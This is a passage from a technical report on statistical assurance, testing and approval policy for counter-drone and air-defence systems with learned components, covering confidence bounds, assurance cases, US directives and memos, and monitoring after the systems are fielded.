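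*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a method under changes larger than its calibration allowed for. The method lets a robot decline to act when every available action looks unsafe, and aims to keep safety violations below 5 per cent. The median violation rate stayed between 2.7 and 4.4 per cent in four settings, including one with different tasks. In a fifth, where the calibration had covered noise up to about 0.20, the rate reached 8.7 per cent at noise of 0.25 and 11.2 per cent at 0.30. This gradual failure is reassuring for noise, but there is no reason to expect the same with a new type of missile.

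The recommended remedy is to calibrate over a slightly wider range of conditions than the robot will meet. A counter-drone team can do the same for wind, range and speed. This works much less well for the threat itself, because an opponent has no reason to stay near the tested distribution and may not need a new weapon to leave it. Suppose the classifier always fails on a drone approaching from one angle, and that 2 per cent of random flights use that angle. A team has a 30 per cent chance of flying 60 trials without meeting it. An opponent who discovers the angle can use it every time, raising the failure rate from 2 per cent to 100. Distance limits are safe against such an opponent only when they are based on physical constraints.

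### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor combines test results with what they believed before the tests. The calculation usually needs a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend one. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) needs only the assessor's confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some goal ε. It then finds which of the priors consistent with that confidence gives the least favourable answer.

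After *n* clean tests, the confidence that the failure probability is below a required value *p* is at least

θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Suppose the assessor is 70 per cent confident before testing that the counter-drone system fails at most 1 per cent of the time. After 60 trials without a failure, the assessor can be 96 per cent confident that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time. If the initial confidence was only 20 per cent, the same trials support 75 per cent confidence that it fails less than 5 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent takes a total of 106 trials without a failure.

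The assessor's prior confidence makes a large difference for cars too. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a car must drive without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. It needs 69 million miles if the assessor was already 90 per cent sure that it was 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor was only 10 per cent sure. Kalra and Paddock's calculation gives 275 million. Any reduction in testing has to come from earlier evidence, such as the verification of a simple backup system.

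Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous than the first, the car needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident, the car needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 per cent it needs 170 million. The 170 million miles exceed the first city's total because the assessor's strong belief about the car's safety applied only to the first city.

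Using a defensive system against a new threat is like testing a car in one city and then driving it in another. Under one formula for such cases, an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that the second city is no worse than the first, and who does no testing there, can never be more than about 77 per cent confident that the car will meet its target there, however many miles it drives without failure in the first. After a certain point, further success in the first city lowers confidence in the second, because a nearly perfect record makes it more likely that the second city is worse. The same applies to a team that tries to show that its system works against hypersonic missiles by shooting down more missiles of older types.

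The belief that new threats are no harder than old ones is the weakest part of the argument when an opponent looks for the hardest threat. Prior evidence is more reliable when it doesn't depend on the kind of threat, as with a verified rule that flags anything flying towards the port above a certain speed.

A calculation can be too optimistic overall even if one part of it is cautious. Zhao and colleagues warn that the prior that is worst for one measure, such as confidence in a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs in which failures aren't labelled as false alarms or misses, even when they try to use the data conservatively.

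The correct label can also be hard to establish afterwards. When a car's safety monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing it from recordings made before the braking. A counter-drone team has the same problem if its system destroys an object before anyone identifies it. The team should keep the sensor data from before each shot and count misses and false alarms separately.

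### Claims about several conditions

Like any average, a single limit can hide a bad result in one condition. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating components that learned by trial and error, certifies a minimum average score from *N* runs:

average score ≥ observed average − (*b* − *a*) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2*N*)

Here *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible scores, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 runs, scores from 0 to 1 and δ at 5 per cent, the margin is 1.2 points. With 60 runs it is 16 points, so 60 successes would support a claimed success rate of only 84 per cent. The zero-failure bound gives 95 per cent from the same runs because it relies on each result being either a success or a failure.

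*CORE-RL* also notes that certifying a whole operating domain requires guarantees that hold in several conditions at once. Suppose a team runs 59 trials in each of ten conditions, enough to support a 5 per cent limit on the failure rate in each. If it makes a claim only when all 590 trials are free of failures, the usual 95 per cent confidence applies to all ten limits together. But if it drops the conditions that had failures and makes the claim for the rest, the chance of at least one false claim can reach 40 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the team needs 104 failure-free trials in each condition it makes a claim about.

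These limits and the simulator correction by Badithela and colleagues depend on a random sample. The limits don't apply if a planner picks the ten most convenient days.

### Dividing sixty flights

Suppose a team can afford 60 live flights. It expects 80 per cent of threats to be a familiar quadcopter, 10 per cent to be a fixed-wing drone that it has never tested but can buy, and 10 per cent to be kinds that it cannot get. The table gives the 95 per cent confidence limits if every flight succeeds.

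| Quadcopter flights | Fixed-wing flights | Limit on the average failure rate | Limit if an opponent picks the worse of the two drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 23.9% | 100% |
| 53 | 7 | 14.4% | 35% |
| 30 | 30 | 17.6% | 9.5% |

Moving only seven flights to the new drone lowers the first limit by more than nine points. If threats arrive in the expected proportions, moving more flights weakens the average claim, because the quadcopter is much more common. If an opponent picks the drone, an equal split is best. The last column leaves out the kinds of drone that the team could not get, and there is still no limit against an opponent who has one of those.

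Bishop and Povyakalo recommend a similar precaution. In their example, a rare class has six tests. Adding 300 more, a tenth of the original total, keeps the limit to 0.22 per cent instead of 4 per cent when the class becomes more common. They also suggest a minimum number of tests for every class. For a plan with 4,600 tests and 50 rare classes, a minimum of five tests per rare class would add at most 250 tests.

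A few flights against a new kind of drone are even more useful for finding serious weaknesses. If the system misses the new drone half the time, three flights have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one miss. Three successes prove very little, since the upper confidence limit on the miss rate is still 63 per cent, compared with 95 per cent after one. A sensible plan would fly each available new kind about three times, investigate any failure, and allocate the remaining flights according to who chooses the threat.

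Repairs quickly use up a limited number of tests. Bishop and Povyakalo assume that engineers who correct the software after a failure start the tests again from zero. A team that retrains a component often can't run enough tests to start over, but it can count the old successes in full only if it is certain that the new version is no worse. The team also has to count every flight of the version it reports on, because leaving out early failures is like resubmitting a component until it passes by luck.

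### Wording the claim

Managers and buyers will probably repeat the claim without the calculation, so the claim itself has to include the conditions. The example assumes that the team used quadcopters for all 60 flights.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4 of the counter-drone system, frozen before the first flight |
| Conditions | Three models of quadcopter, in daylight without heavy rain, with all sensors working, at one airport |
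| Tests | 60 live flights, drawn at random from these conditions; 60 successes; no flights left out |
| Bound | At most 4.9% of such drones get through, with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions | The flights were independent; real quadcopters will come in the same mix; observers would have noticed any failure |
| Exclusions | No fixed-wing or home-built drones, no night flights, no swarms, and no opponent who had studied the system |
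| Effect of the exclusions | If 20% of real threats fall outside the tested conditions, the limit is 24%; for an opponent who uses only those, the tests give no limit |

If the team also used Good–Turing estimation, a distance limit or a prior belief, it should give the figure with and without it and state the evidence for it, so that a reader who rejects the assumption can use the weaker figure. The 20 per cent in the last row is a judgement, so the team should say whose it is and give the limit for at least one higher value. If a summary has room for only one figure, 24 per cent is safer, because readers will assume the figure covers every drone that might come.

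## Deciding whether to field the system, and testing it afterwards

A limit on the failure rate describes one part of a system's performance. The official who approves the system must combine this limit with evidence about harmless aircraft, operators and fallbacks, and must decide while some threats are still untested.

### An assurance case for an airport

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Its writers break a claim about that use into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a test, an analysis or a record to support it, and then list the remaining doubts. An official who has only test reports must guess how the results together support a decision.

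Suppose the main claim is that version 4 of a counter-drone system is acceptable at one airport for six months, with an operator approving every engagement. The table lists five claims that would support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The system stops three models of quadcopter in daylight | 60 live flights without a miss | All 60 took place in July |
| It seldom mistakes an aircraft for a drone | 3 million flights at ten airports without a wrong engagement, with weapons disconnected | Few of those aircraft had faulty identification equipment |
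| Operators can stop a wrong engagement in time | Timed trials with realistic false flags | The trials lasted a week, and attention may fade over months |
| Against untested threats, the airport is no worse off than without the system | Guards, shelters and runway closures stay in place | Staff may relax because they trust the system |
| Someone will notice if one of these claims stops being true | A monitoring plan and an expiry date | A missed drone may leave no record |

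The fourth row covers fixed-wing drones, home-built drones, night attacks, swarms and an opponent who has studied the system. The 60 flights provide no evidence about these, so the team does not claim that the system would stop them. Instead, it makes a weaker claim that depends on keeping the airport's other protections, which it can support without a recording of a new threat. If the team left this row out, the case would look stronger, and a reader could assume that the first row covered every drone.

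A doubt can concern the claim itself, for example when a pilot reports that the system missed a quadcopter. It can also concern the evidence, such as a missing log for the third day of flights, or the step from evidence to claim, such as using July's results to predict performance in January. For each doubt, the team should provide more evidence, narrow the claim, or ask a named official to accept the risk in writing.

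The main claim depends on all five supporting claims. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, that guarantees only 75 per cent confidence in all five together. More evidence for the best-supported claim hardly helps, so the next test should address the weakest one.

Developers can also write an assurance case to persuade, choosing claims they already know how to support. An independent reviewer should therefore write the strongest case against fielding the system, and the developers should have to answer it.

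### Field, limit, supervise or wait

The official can let the system engage automatically, restrict where and when it does so, require an operator's approval, or wait. A simple estimate of yearly harm helps to compare these choices:

harm = *a* × (1 − *s*) × *L* + *F* × *w* × *H*

The first part is the harm from drones that get through, where *a* is the number of attacks a year, *s* is the share the system stops, and *L* is the harm from one successful attack. The second is the harm from engaging something harmless, where *F* is the number of harmless flights a year, *w* is the chance of wrongly engaging each one, and *H* is the harm from one wrong engagement.

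Suppose the airport has 365,000 flights a year, and the team cautiously estimates that the system stops 76 per cent of attacks and wrongly engages one flight in a million. Suppose also that shooting at an airliner is 50 times as bad as letting a drone through, and that an operator approves 90 per cent of correct engagements in time and blocks 95 per cent of wrong ones.

| Choice | Attacks stopped | Wrong engagements a year | Yearly harm, in units of *L* |
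|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 0 | *a* |
| Operator approves each engagement | 68% | 0.018 | 0.316*a* + 0.9 |
| Automatic engagement | 76% | 0.365 | 0.24*a* + 18.3 |

Waiting is best if the airport expects fewer than about 1.3 attacks a year, operator approval is best between about 1.3 and 228, and automatic engagement is best above that. An airport in peacetime would hardly ever see more than 228 attacks a year, but a military base in a war might.

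Limits on when the system may engage automatically can change which setting is better. If the airport allows automatic engagement only while it has stopped all flights, *F* is close to zero, and the faster automatic setting is better during those hours. The airport still needs a plan for attacks at other times.

A poorly tested defence is often better than none, which is the usual argument for early fielding, but that argument depends on everything else staying the same. Suppose an airport already avoids 80 per cent of the harm from an attack by closing the runway and sheltering people. If it keeps doing this and adds the supervised system, about 6 per cent of the harm remains. If it relies on the system alone, 32 per cent remains, compared with 20 per cent before it bought the system. An early system may also reveal to an opponent how the defence reacts, and it can fire on its own side.

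American missile defence shows that fielding a system early does not ensure that harder tests will follow. According to DOT&E, the Secretary of Defense gave the Missile Defense Agency special authority in 2002 to deploy new capabilities as soon as technologically possible. THAAD and Aegis have since defended Israel against real missiles, which supports the decision to field them. But more than two decades later, DOT&E still limits its conclusion about the homeland system to a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

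A team can also field a system with operator approval and keep testing it against new drones. Waiting to field it makes more sense when a short test could reveal a dangerous fault, such as treating every aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile. The team can run that test with the weapons disconnected, before anyone relies on the system.

### The counter-drone memos of 2026

Recent US policy puts more weight on avoiding delay. Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up approvals for counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Approvers are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need.

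Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The correction mainly concerned which lawyers coordinate the reviews.

An interim approval is a sensible way to field a system that has not been tested in some conditions, if it specifies the software version, the site, the tests still due and an end date. If those tests are never run, repeated extensions could make the approval permanent. The phrase "low or manageable risk" needs care, because tests can show low risk only in the conditions they covered.

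The paperwork favours approval. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, but the department's release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, mentions no matching record for approvals. A short written statement of what nobody had tested would correct this with little extra work. The release also says that the memo leaves the rules for operational use unchanged and does not authorise compromises to public safety.

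The memo also requires approvers to use test results from other services and agencies when commanders face the same threat. This avoids paying twice for the same flights, but the same drone can be much harder to recognise at a new site. Similarly, the radar classifiers were much worse at recognising familiar vehicles in cluttered scenes. An approver should therefore compare the site, sensors and background as well as the threat, and order a few local flights where they differ.

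### Directive 3000.09 and its exemptions

The main American rule on weapons that select targets is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so a programme that tests only against fixed targets does not meet the requirement. The directive applies to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input, and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that a person has selected.

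Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but many air defences do not. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers, provided they target objects rather than people. A counter-drone gun at a base could qualify. It is less clear whether a shield for a whole country, such as Golden Dome, would count as local defence, or whether its most automatic settings would count as supervised.

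The exemption removes the senior approval and keeps the testing requirement. It is reasonable because a ship under missile attack cannot wait for a person to select each target. But it also lets a service skip the department's strictest review when fielding the kind of system most likely to meet a fast, unfamiliar threat.

A weapon may count as semi-autonomous even when its software makes most of the decision, for example if a learned classifier recommends a target and an operator accepts it within seconds. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that no one can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This approach would suit learned components better, because a classification error is just as dangerous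 when a hurried operator approves it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials apply the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the review process to particular weapons.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which originated in the test office, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It also assigns responsibilities, unlike the department's guidebooks on developmental testing, which programmes generally do not have to follow.

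The American directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and unarmed aircraft, so it does not cover intrusion detection or most collision avoidance. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence. In its guidance for civil aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define an operational design domain and show that the training data and the trained model are adequate for it. The guidance covers models that stop learning before approval. This approach fits collision avoidance well, because weather and ordinary traffic do not adapt to defeat the system. An air defence system also needs the American directive's test against an adaptive opponent.

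### The June 2026 memorandum and the defence bills

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. No updated version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

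The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". National security agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is both reliable and robust. The robustness requirement gives testers an official reason to examine threats outside the design domain, although the memorandum does not set the level of performance. It also calls for standard test methods within 120 days, but allows officials to keep some of them unpublished.

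US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to analyse the risks of changing the directive. In a letter to the Pentagon, he asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The Pentagon missed the deadline, but it may be taking longer for many reasons, so the delay does not show whether 90 days was enough.

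A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June would write the directive's existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and require systems to keep records of how they selected targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning.

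The repository would be especially useful for unseen threats because a near miss may be the only warning before an opponent repeats an attack elsewhere. Its value would depend on whether independent testers could see the original sensor data or only a summary.

### Who judges the evidence

The Senate draft would make DOT&E responsible for checking that systems work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

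The cuts began in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered the office to drop "non-statutory or redundant functions" and reduce its civilian staff, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In November 2025 he told the department to reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements so that it could field weapons faster.

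The complaint about speed has some basis. GAO found that 79 major weapon programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, compared with 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019. Programmes often blame their delays on problems found in testing. GAO's explanation is that many programmes begin with unrealistic assumptions and tests reveal the consequences late. If so, less oversight would bring a weapon into service sooner, but with its faults uncorrected.

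GAO recommends involving testers when a programme first plans its strategy, testing in repeated cycles, giving testers the developers' digital models and collecting users' opinions throughout. It found that the policies governing most weapon spending largely omitted these practices. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO sent its draft to the department months before the November memo, so it did not assess that change.

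Cutting DOT&E's non-statutory functions could especially affect learned components. The law requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major programmes, but some of its other duties, such as setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding, appear in Directive 3000.09, which the department can change by itself. Those duties would be harder to drop if Congress put them into law.

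The office observed few missile defence tests even before the staff cuts. Of the 22 test events it lists for fiscal year 2025, it observed three of the 12 that began before May and two of the ten that began later. These numbers are too small to show whether the cuts had any effect.

Involving testers early can also weaken their independence, because a tester who helped plan a system may be reluctant to fail it. A programme could use one group to work with the developers from the start and another to keep the sealed threat families and judge the finished version.

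### Recording use and watching for drift

Once a system is in use, its operators collect the evidence that the tests lacked. They should record raw sensor data, the classifier's scores, the software version, what the operator did and what the object turned out to be. Storing everything may be impossible, so the system can keep the data around every alarm and a random sample of the contacts it dismissed, because a record of alarms alone would include the false alarms but hardly any of the misses.

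Even a good sample contains few misses. If one dismissed contact in 1,000 is really a drone, checking 300 each month will reveal a missed drone in only about a quarter of months. The team therefore also needs reports from pilots, guards and other sensors.

Drift monitoring looks for gradual changes. Suppose a system handles 100 familiar contacts a day and its novelty detector normally flags five. The team wants to know if the average rises to eight, but eight or more flags occur by chance on about one day in eight. A cumulative sum is more dependable:

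*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − 6.5)

Here *x*<sub>t</sub> is the number of flags that day, and 6.5 is halfway between five and eight. At the normal rate, *S* tends to fall back towards zero. If the average rises to eight, *S* grows by about 1.5 a day and passes an alarm level of 10 in roughly a week. The calculation assumes contacts are independent, so a single large flock of gulls could set off the alarm.

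This catches a dirty lens or a change of season. It is too slow to catch a new missile, and a steady number of alarms does not prove the system is still working, as the ageing Android malware detectors showed.

### Analysing each first encounter

The team should investigate each new threat separately, even if the system stopped it, because a correct result can hide a problem. For example, the classifier may have labeled a new drone as a known type, and the interceptor may have hit it anyway. The team should save the data before anyone changes the software, identify the object from evidence other than the classifier's label, and replay the encounter on the software version that was running at the time.

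The team then has to decide whether the threat was a new type, a known type in new conditions, or a reaction to the defence. If the new conditions were winter weather, for instance, adding winter recordings may solve the problem, but if the opponent was reacting to the defence, a red team has to work out what they will try next. In the meantime, commanders can restrict the system, for instance by requiring approval for any contact that resembles the new one.

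Developers also want each recording for training, while evaluators want it for testing. If there are several encounters, developers can have the earlier recordings and evaluators can keep the later ones sealed. If there is only one, evaluators should test on its recording before developers train on it.

In fiscal year 2025, analysis of real engagements helped the Missile Defense Agency improve its software and the way crews use the systems. Such analysis requires access to the data, however, and DOT&E does not explain why it lacks access to the Army's Patriot data. Secrecy may justify limiting who sees such data, but it is a weak reason to withhold them from an office that already publishes classified assessments.

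### Which updates need a new operational test

After an encounter, developers usually want to retrain the component. They should run the old and new versions on the same recordings before fielding the new one. Suppose there are 2,000 recordings, and the new version corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes but makes 25 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time, so this is only modest evidence of improvement. The new mistakes may matter more than the net gain of 15. If 20 of the 25 involve one drone at dusk, the update has created a weakness that an opponent could use.

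Recordings cannot show how operators will respond to the new version or how an opponent will adapt to it. This matters for THAAD, because the Missile Defense Agency has been changing the system's radar hardware and software, and its fire control software, in response to real events. DOT&E says these updates should undergo appropriate operational testing. It does not say whether they include learned components, but the concern applies to any system that engineers have adjusted to fit the last attack.

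Under Directive 3000.09, weapons that require senior approval need it again if their algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. A change by the opponent can therefore require a new approval even if the software is the same. The 2026 counter-drone memo sets a narrower rule for weapons safety reviews, which are separate from senior approval. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials should treat retraining a learned component as a change of configuration, because new data on one threat can alter the component's response to others.

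Neither rule tells a team how much to test after each kind of change. The table gives a workable minimum.

| Change | Minimum test before use |
|---|---|
| Display or logging software, with identical classifier outputs | Replay of stored recordings |
| New alarm threshold | Replay, live traffic with weapons disconnected, and a timed trial if operators will receive more flags |
| Retraining on known threats | Separate regression tests for each threat family and condition, sealed families and a few live flights |
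| Retraining for a new threat or an opponent's reaction | The same tests, new attacks by a red team and a new operational test |
| New sensor, weapon or type of site | New operational test |
| Less human control | New operational test, and senior approval if the system loses its exemption |

During a war, crews may need an update before a range can prepare a test. Leaving them with a known fault could be worse than giving them a partly tested repair. Interim approval is appropriate in this case if crews can quickly restore the old version and the operational test has a fixed date. Suppliers should not be able to skip the process by sending updates on their own. The June memorandum directs agencies to prevent companies from making material changes, without the government's knowledge and approval, to AI systems that troops depend on.

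Losses from small updates can also add up. Suppose a retraining still counts as minor if it lowers accuracy on an old threat by half a percentage point. After ten such updates, the system could be five points less accurate on that threat without having failed a regression test. Evaluators can prevent this by comparing every new version with the last one that passed an operational test, instead of with the version it replaces.
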